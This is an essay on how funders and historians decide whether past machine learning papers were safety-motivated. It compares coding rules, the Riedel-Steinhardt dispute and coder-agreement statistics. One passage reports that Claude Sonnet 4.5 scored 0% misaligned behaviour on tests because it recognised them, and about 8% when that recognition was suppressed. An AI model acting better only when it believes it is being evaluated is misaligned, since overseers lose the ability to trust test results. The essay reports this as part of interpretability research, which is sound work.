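# Deciding whether machine learning research was motivated by safety

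## Why the motive behind past research matters

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do now or might do later. People who fund the field or write its history sometimes have to decide which older machine learning papers had that aim, and many papers could be classified either way. For example, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the first paper that the AI company Anthropic released, gives "the problem of technical AI alignment" as its motive. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, objects that Anthropic had no assistant to align at that point and was inventing one to have something to train. A coder (someone who sorts papers by a written test) who trusts the paper's stated motive will mark it as safety research, but one who looks at what the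 team built may mark it as capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more powerful.

If a paper later helps safety researchers, classifying it as safety research makes it an example of planned work succeeding, while classifying it as capabilities research makes it an example of safety benefiting from work people did for other reasons. An argument about how to run the field depends on examples of the second kind.

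### The argument from unforeseen payoffs

An impact story, also called a theory of impact or theory of change, explains in advance how a piece of research would make AI safer. Some people think researchers should not have to supply one. They argue that work done with no thought of safety has often helped safety anyway, in ways the researchers could not have explained beforehand. Such a benefit is called an unforeseen payoff. If the field had required an impact story from everyone, they say, it would have rejected that work, and it would reject similar work in the future.

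Some AI safety researchers already ask for a theory of change in practice. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, includes a "Theory of Change" for the research agenda of a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the essay that sets out this agenda, advises researchers to start a focused project from a theory of change, pick a problem that lies on its path, and turn it into a task they can test on today's models.

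Ngo objected in a comment on the essay that a theory of change is nearly impossible to identify in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Shimi (2022) makes a related point about early promise in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, noting that Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's system.

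*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) lists academic work with implications for alignment. The list includes AIXI (2000), a mathematical model of a theoretically optimal learning agent, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The essay concludes from this list that AI safety is less neglected than donors assume. It does not settle how often scientists solve a problem without meaning to, which is the question that matters here.

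It does offer a rough model of how much academic work is relevant. The model starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplies by a relevant share:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C and S are the fractions of AI work that go to capabilities and to short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. The researchers' aims have no term of their own and enter only through a discount, which treats a unit of adjacent academic work as 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at advanced AI.

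That 80% is a guess, and readers of the essay disputed it. Vojta Kovařík asked how much less useful a person's work becomes if they have never heard of the risk from advanced AI, and would not have been surprised by a loss of 10% or 98%. The remaining value differs 45-fold between those two cases. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought the true loss was well above 80%, because alignment probably needs focused attention. Shlegeris noted that the essay lists nine academic contributions from two decades, but ranks two that the dedicated safety community made in a single year above them. Past research could in principle narrow the range of estimates, but only after someone has decided which past researchers lacked the safety motive.

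Other objections would stand even if the record were strong. Replying to Ngo, Rohin Shah argued that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected work sometimes pays off and want some fraction of the field to do it, but they expect the field to do too much of it because researchers enjoy it. A long list of past payoffs does not answer that concern, because it doesn't show whether one more researcher should do undirected work.

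### Three claims about past work

People who make the argument can mean any of three things about a paper that later helped safety:

- (a) Safety was not among the authors' motives.
- (b) Nobody foresaw the benefit to safety.
- (c) The work would have failed a demand for a written impact story.

A hypothetical case shows how claims (a), (b) and (c) differ. Dana, a statistician at a weather service, writes a paper on how to tell when a forecasting network is receiving data unlike any it was trained on. Dana wants better storm forecasts and has never thought about AI safety, so claim (a) is true. A friend who reads the draft points out that the same check could warn operators when a powerful AI system enters an untested situation, and years later safety researchers use it for that purpose. The friend foresaw the benefit, so claim (b) is false. Claim (c) is probably false too, since Dana could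 have turned the friend's remark into an acceptable impact story in an afternoon.

In another version of the example, the paper is the same but Dana's history is different. Dana took up the problem out of worry about AI, but could say only that unfamiliar data seemed important, and a strict reviewer would have sent the proposal back. Claim (a) is now false and claim (c) is true.

The case against demanding impact stories depends on claim (c). Showing that past research was not motivated by safety does not establish (c), because people can write plausible impact stories for work they chose for other reasons. Ngo thinks this is easy, since the future could unfold in so many ways that almost any line of research will look helpful in some scenario. Showing that nobody foresaw a project's eventual benefit does not establish (c) either, because reviewers can approve a project for one promised benefit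 and it can then deliver another that nobody had imagined.

The debate focuses on motive largely because there is evidence of it. Researchers give reasons in their papers and sometimes recall them later. To prove claim (b), a historian would have to show that no one anywhere had the thought, and claim (c) concerns a review that never took place. People therefore use motive as a stand-in for both claims, although it can mislead them.

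Some of the best evidence for claim (c) comes from people who plainly cared about safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the theory of safe advanced AI, but MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) recommends sometimes approaching questions out of curiosity, because a purely practical outlook tempts researchers to rely on shaky premises in order to settle questions early. If work done in that spirit succeeds, it is evidence against requiring researchers to explain how their work will have an impact, but it doesn't support the idea that safety benefits from people who ignore it.

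In a more recent case, a team at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. Christina Lu led the team, under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Nanda and colleagues report that the team spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. Practical tests became apparent only after that, such as whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to trick into misbehaving. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had looked for such tests at the start.

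One project can even support both sides. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate was about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with this project as a good example of practical research, and later says it began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Whether such a project can meet a demand for an impact story depends on when the demand is made. Nanda and colleagues would let an exploratory project run for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before it has to show a practical use, and they accept a use that the researchers find only afterwards.

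### Kinds of motive

A paper's stated motive is the reason it gives for the work, and a private motive is a reason the researcher had at the time but left out. A researcher who worries about catastrophe may not say so because reviewers would find the subject odd. Another may mention safety because the word attracts staff and goodwill, even though the main aim is to build a better product.

For reasons of the latter kind, Ngo does not treat stated motives as authoritative. One example is the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its developers presented it as a step towards supervising more capable systems. Ngo thinks the resulting papers differ little from what a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have written. That may well be right, but it cannot show that the stated motive was false, because a paper that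 either motive would have produced is not evidence for one over the other.

Funders' motives may differ from those of the researchers they fund. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, ran a grant programme for AI safety. According to a commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, several of the grants went to academics outside the safety community whose fields were potentially relevant. Anyone who classifies papers by funding source would count theirs as safety-motivated, though some of these academics might not describe their work that way.

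Whether research was later used for safety is also separate from its motive. The same essay defines AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling highly advanced AI. By that definition, adversarial training, a 2015 technique that trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, is safety work because a later safety proposal drew on it. The definition suits a survey of useful research, but it would make a study of unforeseen payoffs impossible. Every paper that turned out to help would count as safety research, leaving no payoffs from other research to study.

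People can also join the same project for different reasons, and one person can have several motives. Ngo recalls the OpenAI researcher John Schulman presenting WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the web, as an alignment project, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. The argument drew in several researchers who cared about alignment, although Schulman worked primarily on reinforcement learning, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo also admits joining OpenAI in large part for prestige and closeness to power.

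From here on, safety-motivated research means research done at least partly because its authors wanted to reduce harm from AI systems. A yes-or-no code based on this definition doesn't record how much safety mattered, so researchers get a "yes" whether safety was nearly their whole reason or an afterthought. A coding rule, meaning a written test for sorting papers, could instead require safety to be the main reason, which would change how some papers are classified. A paper is ambiguous if reasonable rules classify it differently, or if careful coders using the same rule disagree about it.

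### Four areas where the coding is hard

**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. A network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, and nobody can read its reasoning directly from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the branch that looks for the computational mechanisms behind a network's abilities. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) wants that branch to aim at full understanding.

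Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often in ways people can't see, to make a model get them wrong. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mistake one animal for another. Researchers study adversarial examples to learn how models fail and to build models that are harder to fool.

Fairness researchers study whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently without good reason. For instance, a lending model might reject creditworthy applicants from one group more often than those from another. Researchers define and measure such gaps, then change the data or the training to reduce them.

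Privacy researchers look for ways to learn from data without exposing the people in it. A trained model can sometimes reveal details of individual records from its training data. One standard defence, differential privacy, adds a measured amount of random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result.

### What "safety" can mean

Whether a paper in any of these areas had a safety motive also depends on which harms count as safety problems. To an engineer, safety often means that a product works reliably. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* describes bringing AI models into hospital radiology clinics, where extra models had to check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. Security researchers think about an adversary who tries to make the system fail or reveal its data, so they may consider a model unsafe even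 if it never errs in ordinary use.

Others want to prevent unfair or degrading treatment. Ngo counts six categories of harm in the introduction to an Anthropic paper on attacking language models to find their faults, and they include reinforcing social biases, generating offensive text and leaking personal information. Ngo calls this sort of work "product safety" or, less charitably, "brand safety". Ngo says most of the alignment researchers at OpenAI saw it as an important step towards guarding against much larger dangers.

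Many people in the AI safety community use "safety" to mean protection from those larger dangers. They worry about transformative AI (TAI), which is AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and about losing control of it. Near-term safety covers the safety and reliability of systems already in use or soon to be, such as self-driving cars. The methods used in the two areas overlap far more than the vocabulary. According to the 2020 essay, the Stanford Center for AI Safety worked on many of the same topics as alignment researchers without mentioning alignment. A coding rule that covers any of these harms would count much of the centre's output as safety-motivated. A rule that covers only harm from TAI would probably exclude most of it, and whatever alignment researchers later borrowed from it would then count as an unforeseen benefit.

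## Written rules for what counts as safety research

Written rules for which papers count as AI safety research classify much of the literature differently. One rule depends on whether concern about TAI motivated the paper, and another on what the work could achieve. Two more depend mainly on its subject.

### Motive and purpose

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), mainly to help donors assess the organizations that produce it. The main criterion for inclusion is that a paper must be directly motivated by the challenge of getting good outcomes from TAI and must contribute substantively to meeting it. The paper doesn't have to mention TAI, because Riedel and Deibel did not want to penalize researchers who leave the subject out for the sake of appearances. But they exclude papers that are merely relevant to safety,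 because there are far too many of them.

To judge motivation, they use a counterfactual test and leave out any paper that someone would probably have written even if nobody had worried about AI safety. In their view, most work on adversarial examples fails this test because interest in capabilities and near-term safety is enough to explain it. They generally exclude papers on the safety of self-driving cars and include papers on the foundations of decision theory for highly general AI. They admit that judging motivation is subjective.

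The core of the database is about 360 journal articles, conference papers, preprints, books and similar research items from 2016 to 2020, produced by 17 organizations that focus at least partly on the safety of TAI. About 570 more items were collected less systematically from earlier years, other organizations and the web. Riedel and Deibel also kept papers that they had found in other bibliographies but rejected, which they tagged "NotSafety", and they tagged borderline papers "AmbiguousSafety". The rejected papers would be a good place to look for unforeseen payoffs, because someone else had thought them worth listing, though some may have been rejected for unrelated reasons, such as addressing the general public.

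The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* classifies research by what it could achieve. An existential catastrophe is one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, such as extinction. Research qualifies if it analyses how AI could cause such a catastrophe and which work could make one less likely. Technical research also qualifies if its success could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. One example is designing objectives that give an AI system no incentive to deceive its overseers. Another is solving a problem that earlier analysis of existential risk identified as important. Solving such a problem out of curiosity would apparently qualify, since this part of the definition sets no condition on the researcher's motives.

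In less obvious cases, the definition again depends on purpose. Work on preventing smaller catastrophes, such as car collisions, or on making AI systems more competent in general counts only if researchers do it as part of a coherent plan to generalize it and apply it against existential risk. Such a plan is very close to an impact story. A paper on collision avoidance by an engineer with no such plan falls outside the definition, and it becomes an unforeseen payoff if safety researchers later borrow the method. The definition does not specify whose plan counts. A laboratory director might have a coherent plan that includes a student's project, while the student only wants to prevent collisions.

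The Future of Life Institute has used the definition to decide who is eligible for its research fellowships, so the definition comes without a count of the papers that meet it. The institute has to judge applicants' research by its potential, because the results don't exist yet. A historian who applies the same definition to old papers already knows which ones succeeded, and will find it easier to see potential in those.

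### Subject matter

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks research trends with analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It counts research as safety research if it focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, under real-world conditions. A system that does well in the laboratory may do badly in use, where the data can differ from its training data and people may try to attack it.

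This definition does not depend on the researcher's motive. Its phrase "intended functions" refers only to the intentions of the people who build or deploy a system. If they have not stated their intentions, ETO assumes they intend nothing that a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, it assumes that the designers of a credit-scoring system do not intend it to discriminate illegally by race. Illegal discrimination therefore counts as a malfunction, which helps bring fairness research within the definition.

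ETO's list of topics that normally count includes robustness (including adversarial examples), explainability, alignment, undesired bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. A new training algorithm that makes models more accurate probably doesn't count, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness. A method for implementing a specific definition of fairness counts, but philosophical argument about what fairness means doesn't. ETO also normally excludes research agendas. The Future of Life Institute's example of qualifying work, however, is a paper that sets out technical problems and argues that solving them would reduce existential risk, so the two rules can disagree even about a paper that is entirely about AI safety.

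ETO's definition excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO notes this under a broader exclusion of research on producing the inputs to AI systems responsibly, apparently because privacy concerns how developers handle data rather than how the finished system behaves. That reasoning fits a method that lets hospitals train a model together without sharing their patients' records. It fits less well when a deployed model reveals a patient's record to a stranger, which seems clearly to be an adverse side effect. Because ETO excludes only "most" of this work, research on that problem could still qualify.

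The compilers of a 2026 dataset drew the lines differently. They had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, which covers frontier models (the most capable ones) and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
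- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

ETO's definition covers the first three of these classes, at least in part. In the conference dataset, a paper can belong to only one class, so papers on fairness or on making classifiers reliable don't count as safety papers. The dataset also splits some fields between classes. Explainable AI is classed outside safety, but interpretability is the largest safety subdomain, with 657 papers. Another 298 safety papers are about adversarial robustness.

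Since the model is given only titles and abstracts, the way authors present their work probably has a large effect on how it is classified. Two papers could describe the same method for tracing a network's internal computation and be classified differently because one abstract mentions misalignment and the other mentions user trust. A rule about subject matter can therefore end up sorting papers partly by stated motive, even if nobody intended it to. The compilers acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy and publish the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check it.

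### What the totals measure

ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organization. It puts these at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The conference dataset contains 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of all accepted papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

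These totals depend on where the compilers looked as well as on how strict their definitions were. Riedel and Deibel's database has 92 technical safety papers from 2019, about ten times as many as the conference dataset has for that year. A looser rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Riedel and Deibel also accepted preprints, journal articles, theses and books, while the later dataset covers only papers accepted at three selective conferences. ETO searched more widely than either, using a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles in all subjects.

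The percentages also don't show which definition is broader, because they are shares of different literatures. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. The conference dataset's 4.2% is a share of a much smaller and more selective literature.

Even ETO's editions aren't directly comparable with each other. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, of which 40%, or about 12,000, had American authors. That is slightly more than the latest edition reports for a later and busier period. The difference is more likely to come from a change in the data than from a decline in American research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations, and ETO has also changed its underlying sources. ETO covers only articles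 with an English title or abstract, which leaves out a significant amount of research from China and elsewhere.

ETO produces its totals with a classifier that imitates human judgement. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to help build and test it. In testing, 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research had that label from the staff, and it found 79.8% of the articles that the staff had labelled as safety. If those rates held across the whole collection, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles would be wrongly included and about 10,000 others would be missing. These errors partly cancel out, so the total would be only about 9% too high, but that doesn't help a historian who uses the classifier to decide whether one particular paper was safety research.

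The number of safety papers in the conference dataset could also have risen either because researchers are doing more safety work or because they are more willing to describe their work that way. A classifier that reads abstracts would count both as growth. Adversarial examples were already a common topic at these conferences in 2019, yet the dataset has only nine safety papers of any kind from that year, so the classifier must have put most of the robustness papers of the time in other categories.

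Safety papers can be counted without a written definition. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept the nearly 4,000 that Anthropic's model Claude confidently classified as AI safety. The selection depends on the starting papers and on how Claude interprets "AI safety".

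### Riedel and Steinhardt on what to include

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the database's choices in the comments on its announcement. The discussion centred on verification, which here means proving that a classifier resists adversarial examples. For an input x, a verified classifier f comes with a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε

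where ε is a limit chosen in advance, such as the most that any pixel may change. Trying out attacks cannot establish this, because an attack that nobody has tried might still work.

Two early papers showed how to get such proofs for small neural networks. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) used a larger but simpler region to enclose all the outputs that a permitted change could produce, and checked that the whole region gave the right answer. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calculated an upper limit on the damage any permitted change could do. The database included the paper Steinhardt co-wrote but not Wong and Kolter's, and Steinhardt could not see why. It also left out a later verification method by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues. Steinhardt suspected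 that the database favoured authors with ties to well-known organizations.

Riedel added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next annual review, because their motivation was too near-term. Steinhardt had also recommended some robustness papers by Dan Hendrycks. Riedel doubted these because of the counterfactual test, thinking they would still have appeared in a world where the safety of TAI motivated no research.

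Steinhardt disagreed. Similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but Steinhardt thought it unreasonable to require that a paper be so hard to replace. Most of the database's papers from DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would also fail this test. About half of the DeepMind papers were on almost the same topics as the verification papers that Riedel meant to drop, and some were follow-ups to Wong and Kolter's. Steinhardt agreed that a paper deserves less credit if someone else would soon have written it, but said that this has little to do with motivation.

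The counterfactual test measures whether research depended on somebody's concern about safety, but that person need not be the author. This affects any study that uses the test to find out about motives. Suppose a researcher who fears transformative AI proves a robustness guarantee while twenty security groups are trying to prove the same thing. The researcher has a safety motive, but the paper fails the test because one of the other groups would have written much the same paper. Now suppose a student with no interest in safety solves a puzzle that only alignment researchers have posed. The student's paper passes because nobody would have posed the puzzle without the worry about AI.

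Riedel was willing to drop most of the overlapping DeepMind papers too, and explained that "motivated" referred to what made a topic stand out from all the others someone could study, in particular whether it was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety. The author's altruism was irrelevant. This differs from the published criterion, which ends with Riedel and Deibel saying that they want to support researchers motivated by TAI safety and help them find each other's work.

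Under this reading of the clarification, Riedel rejected papers whose topics gave no special reason to expect a benefit to TAI safety. If one of them later proved useful, it would be better evidence against demanding impact stories than a useful paper that merely lacked a safety motive, because a reviewer with Riedel's standard would have rejected it in advance. A different reviewer might have accepted it, though, since Steinhardt saw obvious promise in the same verification papers.

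Riedel also listed four conditions that any replacement rule should meet:

- It should not depend on a paper's importance or quality.
- It should include papers that are explicitly about TAI safety.
- It should not include every paper that is merely relevant.
- It should not exclude papers just because they fail to mention TAI.

Riedel could imagine giving up the second or the fourth condition. The other two were essential to keep the work manageable.

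Steinhardt answered that these conditions do not settle the disputed cases. Suppose a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and attracted little academic interest. Steinhardt expected that the group's papers would reliably have been included in the database. In reality, verification became a popular academic subject, largely because Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, found promising ways to do it. That seemed to Steinhardt a strictly better outcome, yet the real papers were less likely to be included. Either the MIRI papers should not be included, or MIRI's verification work would be relevant in a way that the real work was not, or inclusion depended on something other than impact.

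Riedel accepted the first of these options and said that the MIRI papers should not have been included. Riedel admitted that they might well have been included anyway, because MIRI would have explained the connection to TAI in the text, where a non-expert could see it. That explanation might also have led a non-expert to overestimate the connection. Where Riedel found such inconsistencies, the only practical remedy was to exclude the whole group of papers.

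Steinhardt suggested including early work that had opened up a productive line of research relevant to TAI, but not every later paper on robustness. The first papers on adversarial examples, by Szegedy and Goodfellow and their colleagues, would qualify. Riedel agreed that an ideal database would do something like this, but could not see how to build one. Even after reading the abstracts of the verification papers, Riedel could not tell that they were notable. Total citation counts would not help, because the relevant citations were those from TAI safety papers. Following those citations or consulting experts about each paper would take far too long for a side project, and neither Riedel nor Deibel had the technical background. They named classifying papers and contacting authors as the two laborious parts of the project.

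Judging results, as Steinhardt does, is the better rule for a guide to useful research. Riedel's counterfactual test penalises success, because once a safety-motivated paper makes a topic popular, further work on it would happen whatever anyone thought of TAI, and so would fail the test. Judging results also spares the compiler from guessing at reasons that authors never wrote down. Riedel's test has a stronger case as a guide for donations, since money does less good when it pays for work that would have happened anyway, and donors can apply the test before the results are known.

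Steinhardt's proposal would count the first adversarial-example papers as safety research because of what they led to, so a historian studying the unforeseen benefits of research cannot adopt it unchanged. The historian needs to judge separately why researchers did the work and what it later contributed. Riedel and Steinhardt each wanted a single rule to cover both questions.

### The proposal to stop coding motive

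In a later forum discussion about academic safety research, a commenter proposed disregarding motives altogether. The commenter argued that much work that could reduce existential risk was not motivated by it, that some of this work is more relevant than work that was, and that the field should therefore learn to judge technical content in order to spend more money well. Another participant had spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites, and found the work quite quick to summarise but its motives hard to make out. A third explained that a paper may exist because the problem is interesting, because it suits a particular student, and because of various thoughts about AI safety, and that an outsider can rarely separate these reasons.

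This is a good argument about funding, because a funder who relies on motive will miss useful work by people who never mention TAI and may fund weak work by people who constantly mention it. Others in the discussion still thought authors should explain how their work bears on safety, as academic authors normally explain why a reader should care. But if researchers stopped recording motives, they could no longer check the claim about unforeseen payoffs.

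Riedel has since helped to set up *The Alignment Journal*, which publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI. The journal announced its scope in 2026, with Riedel as one of two managing editors. Its main criteria are correctness, insight and value to alignment researchers, not the author's motives. A paper's central claim should still matter without reference to any particular model or dataset. The editors will normally reject an interpretability paper that reports findings about a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

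The journal can work this way because it has eight senior editors with expertise in alignment, the kind of help Riedel lacked in 2020. Riedel says the journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor for that field, so its scope depends partly on whom it can recruit. A historian who used publication in the journal as a test of what counts as safety research would get an answer that partly reflected who was available to edit.

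### Four papers under the four rules

The differences are easiest to see in individual papers. Wong and Kolter's paper is an example of adversarial robustness research. For interpretability, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) produced pictures of what the layers of an image classifier respond to and used them to find a more accurate design. For fairness, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed that a model should accept qualified people at the same rate in every group, and showed how to adjust a trained model to do so. For privacy, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train neural networks with differential privacy.

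Riedel's decision on Wong and Kolter is on record. The other entries come from applying each rule as worded. All four papers are too old to appear in the conference dataset.

| Paper | Riedel and Deibel | ETO | Future of Life Institute | 2026 conference dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: Zeiler and Fergus | Out, because the wish for better image classifiers was reason enough to write it | Probably in as explainability, although its stress on benchmark gains counts against it | Doubtful; in only so far as it helps to predict catastrophic behaviour in new situations | Probably reliability and explainable AI, possibly capabilities |
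| Adversarial robustness: Wong and Kolter | Added after Steinhardt's comment, but Riedel expected to drop it | In, as robustness | Arguable; verification counts only so far as it helps to predict catastrophic behaviour | Safety or reliability, depending on how the classifier reads the abstract |
| Fairness: Hardt, Price and Srebro | Out, because concern about discrimination explains it | In, as work on undesired bias | Out, unless part of a plan to reduce existential risk | Ethics and fairness |
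| Privacy: Abadi and colleagues | Out, because concern about personal data explains it | Probably out, with most privacy-preserving machine learning | Out, unless part of a plan to reduce existential risk | Unclear, because no class is named for privacy |

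## What papers, affiliations and funding reveal about motive

Riedel and Deibel's rule requires the person classifying a paper to judge its motive, often from little more than the title and abstract. In 2021, researchers who built a test for language models measured how well other people could apply the rule.

### Sorting papers by their text

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) contains 11 classification tasks of the kind organizations normally give to research assistants, such as spotting complaints on Twitter or unfair clauses in terms of service. One task is to decide whether items from Riedel and Deibel's database are TAI safety research. Riedel also co-authored *RAFT*.

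The human coders were crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online for pay. They received the database's inclusion rule almost word for word, including its counterfactual test, and 50 labelled examples. They had to pass a qualifying round and could search the web. Five of them labelled each of 100 randomly chosen items, and their most common answer counted as the crowd's.

Alex and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of papers a coder marks as safety research that actually are. Recall is the share of all safety papers that the coder finds.

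F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 of 100 papers are safety research, and a coder marks 40 as safety and is right about 30 of them. Precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 0.67. Alex and colleagues also calculated F1 for the "not safety" papers, which would be 0.73 here, and averaged the two, so this coder's final score would be 0.70.

The crowd scored 0.609. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored 0.656 after receiving the instructions and a few of the labelled examples. Always guessing the most common class scored 0.344, because a coder who never uses one of the labels gets zero for that class. That score implies that the most common class made up about 52% of the items. With the classes so close in size, the crowd's score corresponds to about 61 right answers in 100 if its mistakes were spread evenly across the two classes, compared with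 about 50 for tossing a coin.

GPT-3's lead doesn't show that it judged better than people, since a gap of that size could easily come from testing the crowd on only 100 items. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 0.612, and a program that only counted words and short phrases scored 0.556, so vocabulary alone may explain much of the success. The written rule did little for GPT-3 without examples. It scored 0.362 with the instructions alone, although it also did badly without examples on most of the other tasks.

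These results are old, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3. But even a perfect score would only mean matching one database's judgements. In the task's documentation, Riedel says these rest on "a set of subjective criteria we invented" and that the compilers undoubtedly made mistakes in applying them. One example labelled as TAI safety research is a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom on physical catastrophes that could destroy the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole. A newspaper article about teaching AI systems to behave is labelled "not TAI safety research", presumably because the rule excludes writing for the general public. The scores therefore measure how well people reproduced decisions that depended only partly on motive.

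Coding papers by subject seems easier. The precision and recall that ETO reports for its own classifier give an F1 of about 0.76 for safety articles, although that figure covers only one class and a very different collection. Judging what a paper is useful for remains hard, even with recent models. The compilers of the 2026 conference dataset wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found language models poor at this and human judgements sometimes contradictory.

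### Agreement beyond chance

Most collections of papers come without verified labels, so researchers test a coding rule by having two coders apply it to the same papers and comparing the results. The coders' rate of agreement can be misleading if safety papers are rare. They make up about 4% of the 2026 conference dataset, so someone who marked every paper "not safety" would agree with the dataset about 96% of the time but miss every safety paper.

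Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each call 10% of papers safety research and agree on 90% of all papers. If they had labeled papers at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 1% of the papers (0.1 × 0.1) and no to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

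Suppose two coders each mark ten of 100 papers as safety research, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90% of the papers, yet a historian who needs a list of safety papers would have five secure entries and ten disputed ones. Kappa is low here because safety papers are rare. If they made up half of the collection, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Alex and colleagues did not report kappa. If the crowd erred equally often in both directions, its kappa against the database would be roughly 0.2.

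A high kappa wouldn't prove that the coders had found the real motive, because two coders who believe whatever an abstract says will agree even when the abstract is insincere.

### Writing for an audience

Authors choose their words for particular readers, and sometimes an editor adds more. RAFT's labelled examples include an essay by Jacob Steinhardt on what goes wrong when a statistical model rests on false assumptions. In 2018 the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, republished it with a note by Rohin Shah explaining how it relates to learning what humans value. The database classifies this version as TAI safety research. The essay's first examples come from science and economics, so a coder who saw it without Shah's note might well have classified it differently.

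In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. Some effectively opted out, for instance by writing that the section was not applicable, and others wrote so vaguely that the researchers who collected the statements had to guess whether they had opted out. A search of NeurIPS papers for discussion of harm would presumably find much more of it in 2020 than in 2019. The new requirement would explain most of that increase, and researchers' motives need not have changed. Authors also wrote these statements when submitting finished work, so a worry that appears in one may have occurred to them only at the end.

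Alex and colleagues used 200 of the statements for another task, in which coders judged whether a statement mentioned a harmful application of the research. The crowd scored 0.857, far better than its 0.609 on TAI safety. Part of the reason is that the answer key came from contractors who had read the same statements, so the answer was in the text. A coder looking for motive often needs facts that are missing from the text.

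Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied more broadly what machine learning papers present as valuable. They analysed 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, according to a summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, followed by building on earlier work.

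Nearly nine papers in ten promote performance, so a coder can infer almost nothing about motive from finding that value in a paper. A researcher who fears TAI still has to convince reviewers that a new method works, and will report the same kinds of scores as a researcher who wants a better product. The sample makes this worse because it consists of highly cited papers, which other researchers found useful, so their stated values partly reflect what the field rewards. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues from an analysis of this sort that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. That may be right, but it concerns the effects and assumptions of research, and an author can promote a value without having chosen the project because of it.

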